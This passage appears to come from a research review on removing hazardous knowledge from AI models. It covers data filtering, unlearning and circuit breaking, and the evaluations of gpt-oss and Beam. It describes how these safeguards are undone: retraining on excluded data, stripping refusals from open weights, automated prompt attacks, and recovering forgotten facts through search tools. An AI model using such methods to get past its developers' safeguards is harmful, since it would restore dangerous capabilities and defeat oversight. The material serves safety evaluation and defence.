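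A failure would also be ambiguous, because unlearning might have damaged the model's general ability to derive things. Unlearning has sharply lowered reasoning models' scores in mathematics. Yang would check for damage with unrelated questions, such as those in MMLU, but MMLU mainly tests knowledge. A better control would be to have the model prove other theorems of similar difficulty that had not been removed.

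The developer also has to decide how much to remove. Deep unlearning requires that the target cannot be deduced from the remaining facts, whereas Yang's trial requires that it can, since otherwise no model could succeed. In mathematics the axioms entail the theorem, so removing everything that entails it would remove the axioms as well. The developer must therefore stop somewhere between the last lemma before the theorem and the axioms, and the task gets harder the closer the removal comes to the axioms. Testing several stopping points and recording where the model begins to fail would be more informative than reporting a single pass or failure.

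### New theorems

Open problems avoid leakage, because a proof that nobody has found cannot be in the training data. Models' solutions to them are strong evidence that current models can derive new results.

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed the local smoothing conjecture, which is roughly that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models had proved it. The journalist 杨亮 (Yang Liang, 2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that the proof covers every dimension and depends on a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version in Lean the next day. Mathematicians had previously settled the conjecture only in two dimensions, in 2019. Because the local smoothing conjecture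 implies the Kakeya conjecture, the new proof also settles the latter in every dimension. The best earlier result on Kakeya was a 2025 proof for three dimensions.

This was one of many results that month. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a large collection of results from an internal model. It reported in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model attempted. OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved and 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% are counterexamples, so most of the work consisted of general arguments and couldn't have come from searching for a single exceptional case.

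The models that did this still had all their mathematical knowledge and could draw on the published literature, including partial results and the methods behind them. A model with a subject removed would have to work without the material closest to the answer. The proofs show that models can go well beyond what their training data states when the surrounding knowledge is intact, but they can't show how quickly that ability declines as more of that knowledge is removed. Yang's trial would measure the decline if someone could make the removal reliable enough.

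### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker lets people accept a proof without trusting the model that wrote it or knowing in advance what the proof should look like. It can also help with the derivation, because an agent that can run code can submit a draft proof, see which step fails and try again. The agent can also test a conjecture on many small cases before trying to prove it, or search for a counterexample. Wrong attempts then waste only computing time, so a model that is usually wrong can still be useful.

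A proof checker such as Lean verifies only the statement it is given. In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns whether every space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI also argues in the papers that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but that result needs a separate check.

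Someone also has to write the statement in formal language and make sure it expresses the intended question. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results in the collection from early October. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Anyone with the files and enough expertise can settle the remaining doubts at a desk, so these limits are manageable.

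### New proteins

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design protein shapes and sequences using reasoning and code. Researchers normally do this with specialised models trained on biological data.

In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. Onava, a protein company that worked with OpenAI, tested 322 designs and detected binding in 35 (10.9%), according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. At least one design bound to each target. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, but the two rates come from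 separate experiments and are only roughly comparable.

When designing a protein for one target, the model first proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran programs to explore which shapes and amino acids would support that interaction. This is derivation in a meaningful sense, since the model used general knowledge of chemistry and geometry to design a specific new protein. The programs could calculate whether a shape was plausible, but they could not establish that the protein would bind.

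The model succeeded much more often when it started from something that already worked. In a second experiment, it redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound their target, compared with 10.9% for the new binders. The tasks differ in other ways too, but varying a known solution is easier than finding one, and a model would face the harder task if its developer had removed the known solutions.

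oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary of the findings, lists several limits. The specialised tools that screened the candidates mean that the general models didn't carry out the whole process. Binding is also an early stage, and tests of a protein's stability, biological activity and safety come later. Some of the computational benchmarks may reflect memorised examples, so leakage is a concern here as well. The laboratory results are less open to that objection where the designs are new.

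On MotifBench, a computational benchmark, 43.7% of an internal OpenAI model's designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. The benchmark predicts whether a design will have the required structure, which laboratory tests still have to confirm.

Most attempts failed in both mathematics and protein design. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9% of the problems it attempted, and about 11% of the protein designs bound. A computer can fully check a formal proof using the axioms and rules of inference, but Onava had to make the proteins and measure whether they bound. Better models can reduce the number of measurements by raising the share of good candidates, but most of these designs failed to bind even though specialised software had screened them before testing.

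## Filtered models that are handed the missing text

A model that can't derive a missing fact can still be given a document that states it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested how much this matters, using language models they trained from scratch. They kept documents on dual-use biology out of some models' training data, then asked the models questions about it with and without a passage containing the answer. The project was a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

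The researchers wanted a safeguard for open-weight models. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project, refusal training and input filters can plausibly work only while users reach a model through an interface its developer monitors. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the filters and train away the refusals, but can't uncover knowledge the model never acquired.

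### A filter in two stages

The first stage searches every document for terms on a keyword list. To make the list, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, and dropped terms that occur mostly in ordinary biology papers. This left 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the training data without further checks. They made up 91.58% of the documents in the main phase of training.

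In the second stage, a classifier removes the flagged documents that it labels as being about the subject. The classifier is a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers used another model to rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same content in other forms. Preparing and running both stages of the filter took 0.83% as much computing as training one of the models.

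All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion contained more science and more examples of following instructions. To reach that total, the filtered models trained on some of their remaining documents more than once.

For the two filtered models in the main experiments, the web pages were filtered with the keyword list alone, which removed 8.42% of about 410 million pages. In the final phase, the list was again used alone for one model and removed 9.36% of documents. For the other model, both filtering stages were used and removed 4.96%.

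Much of what the keyword list removed was probably harmless. On two sets of labelled documents, it caught 98% of those with proxy knowledge, but only 58% and 44% of the documents it flagged had any. For another model, the researchers removed a document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to be on the subject, which took out just 0.94% of the web pages. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. That suits an experiment on whether a model stays ignorant, but a company selling a model to biologists might choose differently.

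### Answering from memory

Models can do well on WMDP's biology questions without knowing the biology. Guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three large models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues discarded the 405 questions that all three models got right this way, which left 868. They also used a second format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, so it can't eliminate unlikely options by comparing them. Guessing scores 25% in this format too.

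| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list in both phases | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the models had to rate each answer separately, the filtered ones did about as well as random guessing. This is some evidence against the worry that a model will infer removed facts from the rest of its training data. Models of this size didn't infer the missing answers from the more than 90% of documents that remained, which included a good deal of ordinary biology, though larger models might.

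The filtered models' multiple-choice scores are harder to interpret because they remained 9 or 10 points above chance. Some relevant knowledge may have got through the filter, or the models may have been good at eliminating options. On the 405 discarded questions, where elimination is easiest, they scored 49% and 57%. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain their low scores elsewhere, since the unfiltered model and one of the filtered models each gained about two points after extra practice on multiple-choice questions.

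Scores can also rise without any new knowledge. In another experiment, the researchers added false biology documents to the training data to lower the filtered models' scores further, but this often raised them. They suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

Filtering did little damage to general ability. The largest loss in the table is 1.7 points on MMLU, for the model that relied on the keyword list throughout. However, the unfiltered model didn't know much about biology. The researchers stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full set of biology questions. It scored 52.8%, compared with 72.4% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. Filtering therefore removed a modest amount of knowledge, and the experiment can't show how well it would work on a stronger model.

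Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies, and O'Brien and colleagues confirmed this on one such model. They suggest that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a filter can find most of them. A model can be rude or go along with a harmful request without any precise knowledge.

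### Putting the knowledge back by training

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed. Filtering held up against this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, which suggests that the knowledge was absent and not just suppressed.

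Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The researchers are more cautious in their paper, where they accept that 10,000 training steps is not very much and that anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training text may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make and genuinely hazardous material would be harder to assemble. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filtering for less than $100 of computing.

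*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also disputes that missing information alone explains the slow recovery, because how quickly a model relearns can depend on the mathematical form in which its weights are stored.

### Later work on durability

Filtering whole documents is crude because the developer has to keep or discard an entire article about farming, for example, even if only one sentence in it is about a disease. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead, partly because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

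Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject because they didn't have the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Biology stood in for the neighbouring knowledge that a developer would want to keep. Their largest token-filtered model had 1.8 billion parameters, and an unfiltered model could match it at predicting medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they filtered whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost only a little of its knowledge of biology. Some of its answers were nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

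Token filtering was also harder to undo. Restoring the model's performance on medical text took 13 times as many tokens as after RMU, the unlearning method published with WMDP. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many as after RMU.

These results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled a small share of tokens, filtering became much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well.

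*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. As the model trained on the filtered data, the researchers periodically pushed it away from documents that the filter had removed. They also used medicine as the test subject. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, restoring performance on medical text took 2.09 million tokens after this combined training, compared with 0.10 million after document filtering alone and 0.23 million after token filtering. That is about 20 times as many tokens as after document filtering, but still only about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training.

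Document filtering failed after 0.10 million tokens here, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 300 million, but the two studies used different models, subjects and tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training a filtered model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model could answer questions. A model might pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers well before it learns many facts from them. Claims that one safeguard is ten or twenty times as durable as another therefore mean little unless the same study tested both.

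Filtering has been less durable in models of biological sequences. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, with and without data on viral proteins. Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins, more so in larger models, and barely changed performance on other proteins. However, further training on the excluded data restored nearly all of the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing. This estimate leaves out the cost of gathering the data, because most of it is public. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that a genome model could quickly regain excluded capabilities in some cases.

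In one of the protein results, the models did not readily use related material to infer what their developers had left out. When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some groups of viruses, performance fell mainly on those groups, even though data on other viruses remained.

The rest of this work on durability measures relearning rather than reconstruction, so it doesn't show what a filtered model will do with a document in its prompt. Maiwald and colleagues did not test this either, but they suspect that filtering would be less effective in protein models that look up related sequences while running.

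### The same questions with a passage attached

To test how filtered models perform when given documents, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 papers from WMDP's biology forget set and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it but trivial with it. The model being tested sees only the question and the options in the closed-book version, and also sees the abstract in the open-book version.

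The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when the prompt included the abstract. This supports Shumailov and colleagues' argument that even perfect unlearning would fail once the removed material appears in the prompt. The filtered models are a fair test of that argument because they had trained without most of the material.

The result makes sense because filtering out a subject removes facts about it, but not the model's ability to find an answer in a passage. The model learns that skill from all kinds of text, including news reports, encyclopaedia entries and school exercises, so no filter aimed at one subject could remove it without ruining the model.

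Some understanding of the subject can also survive filtering. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the activations of their filtered models and found that these could tell medical from non-medical words almost as well as classifiers trained on an unfiltered model. The classifiers had much more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model that can recognise the subject but is poor at distinctions within it might cope well with a passage that explains its terms and badly with one written for specialists. None of these studies tested that difference.

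The open-book test was also easy by design. If a non-expert finds a question trivial with the abstract in hand, a model may be able to answer it by matching words in the abstract to words in the options. The researchers also did the searching for the model and gave it one passage that contained the answer. A model with a search engine would have to write a query, choose among the results, and recognize when two of them disagree.

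The models also didn't have to combine information from different sources. Each question needed only one abstract, whereas a practical problem may require taking a figure from one paper and a condition from another, then judging whether they fit together. A filtered model might manage all of this, or it might fail at the first step that depends on background knowledge it lacks. The test shows that a model can read an answer from a supplied abstract despite missing facts, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could work out an answer for itself.

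Rathi and Radford say that a sufficiently capable model might learn a filtered subject from just a few examples found with a search tool. They still expect filtering to help, because a model working through an unfamiliar subject will write out a lot of reasoning, which gives a monitoring system more chances to detect what it is doing. This argument is reasonable for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it doesn't apply once the weights are public, because users can then run the model without monitoring.

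### Circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after ordinary training. It is similar to the unlearning methods that alter a model's internal activations. The developer adds small trainable components to several of the model's layers and trains them towards two goals. On text from the retain set, activations should stay as they were. On text from the forget set, they should become orthogonal to the originals. If *h* is the vector of activations that a hazardous sentence produced in the original model, and *h′* is the vector it produces afterwards, the training aims for

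h · h′ = 0

so that h′ has no component in the direction of h. The layers that follow no longer receive the signal that they learned to use, and the model handles the sentence badly.

In the open-book test, filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted giving correct answers even though the abstract contained them. Filtering alone had failed because it only affects what a model knows before it reads the abstract. Circuit breaking scrambles the model's processing when it reads a passage on the forbidden subject, just as it does for a question, so the model can't use what the passage contains.

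This protection makes the model less useful to legitimate users. A doctor who pastes in a paper and asks for a summary may get a poor one, because the components respond to the paper's subject regardless of why the doctor wants the summary. A model that had only been filtered would still be able to help.

Circuit breaking is also much less durable than filtering. Training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats quickly undid circuit breaking in unfiltered models, while filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge after the same training. This suggests that circuit breaking suppresses knowledge without removing it. However, circuit breaking had lowered scores on the multiple-choice version of WMDP further than filtering did, so a developer who relied on that test alone would have chosen it over filtering, which prevents a model from learning the material.

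Filtering and circuit breaking work well together, because filtering leaves less for further training to uncover and circuit breaking makes it harder for a model to use supplied text. Models with both also resisted some prompt-based attacks better than models with filtering alone. No defence in the study withstood attacks that combined different methods.

Refusal training may be another way to add a second safeguard. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. A company could use such training to stop a filtered model from discussing a document that a user supplies, but if the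 model's weights are open, a user could remove the refusals with further training.

### Whether open-book answers provide uplift

O'Brien and colleagues respond to their own open-book result by arguing that if a search tool can supply the answer, the person could have used the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. They also see an advantage for a company that runs its own model, because the company could let trusted users connect the model to a restricted database.

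The reply is convincing for the questions in their test. The abstracts were already available, and Claude wrote the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. A user could therefore answer one in a minute without the filtered model's help.

This argument is less convincing when finding or understanding the document is the hard part, as it may be for a beginner. An agent could also read and compare hundreds of papers, which its user could do in principle but might never finish. The researchers had not trained their models to hold a conversation or use tools, so the experiment could not measure this kind of help.

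## Released open-weight models tested with tools

OpenAI and Reflection AI have both published detailed accounts of how they considered what people could do with their open-weight models after connecting them to a web browser or other software. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. Reflection AI released Beam in October 2026 without describing any filter for biology. Both models can use tools and are much larger than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*.

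### What OpenAI removed from gpt-oss

The larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and was trained on trillions of tokens of text. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company removed harmful chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content with filters reused from GPT-4o, an earlier model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, reports that the company also cut several biology datasets by about half.

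Wallace and colleagues made a rough check of the cut's effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model. The two do about equally well on general tests of science and mathematics, but OpenAI had not halved o4-mini's biology data, so the researchers expected it to do better at biology. After removing both models' refusals, they found that gpt-oss was "not off trend", meaning that its biology scores were about what its general ability would predict. They concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

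Halving the data may have removed too little. A model that sees a fact in forty documents instead of eighty will probably still learn it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on their subject. gpt-oss may also have learned the same material from text that OpenAI did not cut, such as ordinary web pages about science. Or it may have learned less biology and made up the difference by reasoning, since OpenAI trained it to work through problems at length. Only this last explanation would mean that the model had rebuilt missing knowledge.

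All three explanations predict the same scores, so the comparison can't separate them. Closed-book questions about facts that appear only in the discarded text would help show whether gpt-oss had learned them anyway. It would also help to vary the model's reasoning effort, which users can set to low, medium or high. If reasoning was filling gaps in its knowledge, the model should fall behind in biology at the low setting. Wallace and colleagues used the high setting throughout.

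The control is also imperfect because o4-mini is a different model, not a copy of gpt-oss trained on the full data. On a test of short factual questions without a browser, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% correctly and o4-mini 23.4%. OpenAI expected this because smaller models know less about the world. A model that recalls fewer facts but still does as well in biology might be working out the answers by reasoning, or the biology tests might depend less on recall. One of the general tests, GPQA, also includes biology questions, so a loss of biology knowledge could have lowered the trend itself.

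The comparison also does not test the hazard filters. Wallace and colleagues report only one difference between the two models' biology data, the halving, and o4-mini's data may have gone through similar filters.

The researchers also find the result somewhat reassuring, because if halving the biology data did little to weaken gpt-oss, an attacker may gain little by training it on more biology. This is plausible for ordinary biology but less so for the documents that the filters removed completely. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that putting those documents back might have made the model more capable, but they did not test this.

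### The worst case with a browser

Anyone with the weights of gpt-oss can modify it, so testing it only as released would have missed much of the risk. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained the model further to comply with harmful requests and to do as well as possible on biology tasks while using a web browser. They then tested whether it reached the level OpenAI calls "High", at which a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

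OpenAI had already judged o3, one of its closed models, to be below that level. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. In the model card, which covers the release version of gpt-oss, o3 scores higher on that one test too. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the modified gpt-oss and o3 scored about the same on average.

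The modified gpt-oss was generally stronger than the other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, though often by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues had not modified those models or given them the same tools, so an attacker could probably get more from them than the tests showed. When the released gpt-oss was tested without a browser, another open model performed at or near its level on most tests.

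The comparison with human experts was more uneven.

| Test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Median of 42% | Below the experts |
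| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below that expert |

A "strong individual expert" means one at the 80th percentile. For the test on published protocols, the question writers inserted a serious error into a procedure, described the failed result, and asked how to fix it. Every model scored below the median of nineteen scientists with PhDs who took the same test. For the other protocol test, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used that cannot be found online.

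A browser helps less with questions like these. The researchers blocked websites that gave the answers for published protocols, and the unpublished ones had no answers to look up, so the model had to work out what had gone wrong. It could write good answers about biology but was worse than experts at diagnosing a failed experiment. An attacker would have access to the blocked websites but could not look up the cause of a new mistake in the laboratory.

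Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the modified model's improvement in biology to its use of a browser and the removal of its refusals. However, the study doesn't show which facts the model learned from its searches or whether the filters had removed those facts, so the browser's contribution is not a measure of recovered knowledge.

In their cybersecurity tests, where the researchers looked more closely at searches, the model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Many of its failures came from poor time management, clumsy tool use or giving up too early, which a document would not have fixed.

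### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method. One was METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, which published its account in October (METR, 2025). METR examined how OpenAI had estimated the worst case, but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its account to OpenAI for approval.

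METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counts nine of them as adopted. METR counts eight and considers that OpenAI only partly addressed a ninth, the request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High.

That request matters because the decision may have depended heavily on one test. The closed model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except the one on errors in published protocols. METR therefore thought this test was especially important for deciding whether a model was High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. gpt-oss was weak at finding errors, but outsiders can't tell how much better it would have had to be for OpenAI to withhold it.

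The review also left out actors with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then releases the new weights.

### Beam's data and biology scores

Reflection AI is a New York company that has agreements with several US government agencies. It unveiled its first open model, Beam, on 5 October 2026, according to Forlini's *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026). It released the weights on 16 October, according to Marshall's *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026). Beam has 501 billion parameters, over four times as many as gpt-oss-120b.

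Reflection AI published its safety evidence in November, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report describes filtering the training data for harmful content, but the steps it lists remove duplicates, sexual and similar material, and personal data. Elsewhere it says the company also excluded practical material on hacking. It names no filter for biology or chemistry, and leaves filters for individual harms to future models. Nearly a quarter of Beam's training text was about science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

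Beam was released without any reported removal of biology knowledge. Reflection AI compared it with 12 other open-weight models on four biology tests from SecureBio and gave none of the models tools.

| Subject of the test | Questions | Beam's score | Rank among 13 models | Expert reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 48.5% | 8th | 33% |
| Advanced research problems | 96 | 37.9% | 8th | 14% |
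| Virology laboratory methods | 107 | 52.0% | Joint 3rd | 21.1% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 | 61.0% | 1st | 31% |

Beam's first place in the last row means little, because the top five models were within one point of each other. The expert scores are also only a rough guide, partly because each expert answered only questions in their own field on the first and last tests.

Beam scored 62.4% on the chemistry questions in WMDP, where the 13 models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection AI calls this a limited capability. The company reports no chemistry filter, so the score illustrates that a model can do worse than its rivals on WMDP even when its developer hasn't removed anything.

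Reflection AI also tested Beam as an agent on a task called Fragment Design. The agent has to plan how to build a given DNA sequence from shorter pieces, using programming tools and standard biology software, and a program checks the design. Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts (82.1%), which placed it 11th of the 13 models. Three models succeeded every time. Reflection AI left out two more attempts that ran out of time. Counting them as failures lowers Beam's success rate to 77%.

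Beam solved all ten problems at least once in three tries, as did ten of the other models. A user who can check designs and try again would notice little difference between most of these models. The task depends more on computation than on looking things up, but the results don't show that Beam can rebuild removed knowledge, because nobody had removed the relevant knowledge from it. Ten problems are also a small sample, and nobody made the DNA to test the designs.

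### A trial with twenty people

Reflection AI also ran a small trial to see whether Beam would help novices more than Kimi K3 would. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, had scored higher than Beam on two of the four knowledge tests. The 20 participants had no scientific or technical education and at most an undergraduate degree. Ten used each model, without knowing which one they had. Each participant had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus in a laboratory, relying only on their assigned model. An expert marked the plans against 14 weighted criteria.

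The mean score was 6.6 in the Kimi K3 group and 0.4 in the Beam group, but eight of the ten people using Kimi K3 and nine of the ten using Beam scored zero. One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's mean would have been about 1.1.

Reflection AI accepts that the difference is not statistically significant. It sees slight evidence that Beam is the safer model, but concludes only that neither offers novices material uplift. The trial cannot establish even that, because it had no internet-only group against which to measure uplift. With ten people in a group, one score above zero is compatible with a true rate of such scores anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. The outlier is also hard to dismiss, because a model that helps one novice in ten a great deal could be dangerous even if the typical user makes no progress.

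The trial involved no laboratory work, so it could not test whether a plan would succeed or whether participants had the skill to carry it out. It also covered only one virus.

Refusals may explain some of the gap between the groups. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If Beam's users did badly because it refused their requests, their scores are weak evidence of how much hazardous knowledge it has. Someone who trained away the refusals might get much more help from it.

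### What counted as evidence

OpenAI's evidence is stronger on this point because the company removed the refusals from gpt-oss before estimating the worst case. Reflection AI tested Beam's biology with refusals in place and counted them in the model's favour. It also had Gray Swan, a security firm, attack Beam with an automated system that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. The attacks succeeded in fewer than half of the biology scenarios. This is useful evidence about users who only write prompts, but not about those who modify the weights. However, Reflection AI watched people try to use Beam, while OpenAI measured only gpt-oss's own answers.

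OpenAI and Reflection AI both relied heavily on marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the risk from models that people can already download. OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss reached its High threshold. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning the model made no material difference compared with similar open-weight models.

Marginal risk is a reasonable basis for a release decision. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, one more adds little. But this comparison is different from the one needed to judge removal. If s is a model's score on a biology test, the two comparisons are:

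added capability = s(new model) − s(best existing open model)

effect of removal = s(same model without filtering) − s(filtered model)

A filtered model can match its rivals whatever the result of the second comparison. The filter may have failed, the model may have rebuilt the missing knowledge, or the rivals' developers may have filtered their data too. For gpt-oss, the only evidence on the second comparison is the rough comparison with o4-mini. Beam has no biology filter to assess.

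To measure the effect of removal directly, OpenAI would have had to train a second gpt-oss on unfiltered data and give both versions the same tools. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, so training a second one would have been expensive. The result would also have been of little use for a decision based on marginal risk.

The result of such a comparison can change even when the model doesn't. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss was generally more capable. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI judged them competitive with the modified gpt-oss. Although nobody had removed any more knowledge from gpt-oss, the arrival of these models made it easier to release.

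Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could gradually bring open models to the High level. They recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well. Reflection AI later compared its model Beam with 12 others, including gpt-oss-120b, and all 13 scored above the expert reference on laboratory work with human pathogens.

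## Unlearned models that are given search tools

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (August 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues measured how much removed knowledge an agent can get back by searching, which OpenAI and Reflection AI did not do. They made small open-weight models unlearn harmless facts about novels and famous people, then asked them the same questions with and without search tools.

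### Who adds the tools

The study assumes that the developer can train the model before release but has no control over it afterwards. A separate deployer writes the model's instructions and chooses its tools and data. Unlearning fails if the agent's final answer reveals the removed fact, whether the model remembered it or recovered it using its tools.

The deployer may mean no harm. In Chen and colleagues' main example, a developer suppresses what a model has memorised from copyrighted books. Another company then builds a writing assistant on the model and adds web search to make it more accurate, and the assistant finds passages from the books and repeats them. The researchers are concerned with facts that the developer has to keep out of the answer altogether, even with a citation, so they don't count every sourced quotation as a failure. Hazardous knowledge would fall into this category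 of facts.

The questions came from two existing benchmarks, one about the Harry Potter novels and the other, *RWKU* (2024), about 200 famous people whose details are on Wikipedia. The researchers used the first 100 people from *RWKU*. The agent could search the web and two local databases, one of passages from the novels and one of short biographies. Both benchmarks score an answer by how much of the reference answer's wording it contains, up to 100.

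### How much the tools brought back

On the Harry Potter questions, unlearning lowered the score of Qwen-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 37.9 to 9.7. With tools, the unlearned model scored 29.8. The simplest way to express the recovery is as a share of what unlearning had removed:

(29.8 − 9.7) / (37.9 − 9.7) = 20.1 / 28.2 ≈ 71%

On famous people, unlearning lowered the score from 57.7 to 44.6, and tools raised it to 68.6. The same calculation gives an impossible result:

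(68.6 − 44.6) / (57.7 − 44.6) = 24.0 / 13.1 ≈ 183%

An agent can't recover more than its developer removed, so the extra points come from answers that the original model couldn't give either. For example, the researchers asked who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, a collection that influenced Stephen King. Without tools, the original model named Robert Bloch and the unlearned model named R. L. Stewart. With tools, both correctly named H. P. Lovecraft. The benchmark treats this fact as knowledge to remove, but the original model apparently didn't know it, so finding it was ordinary research.

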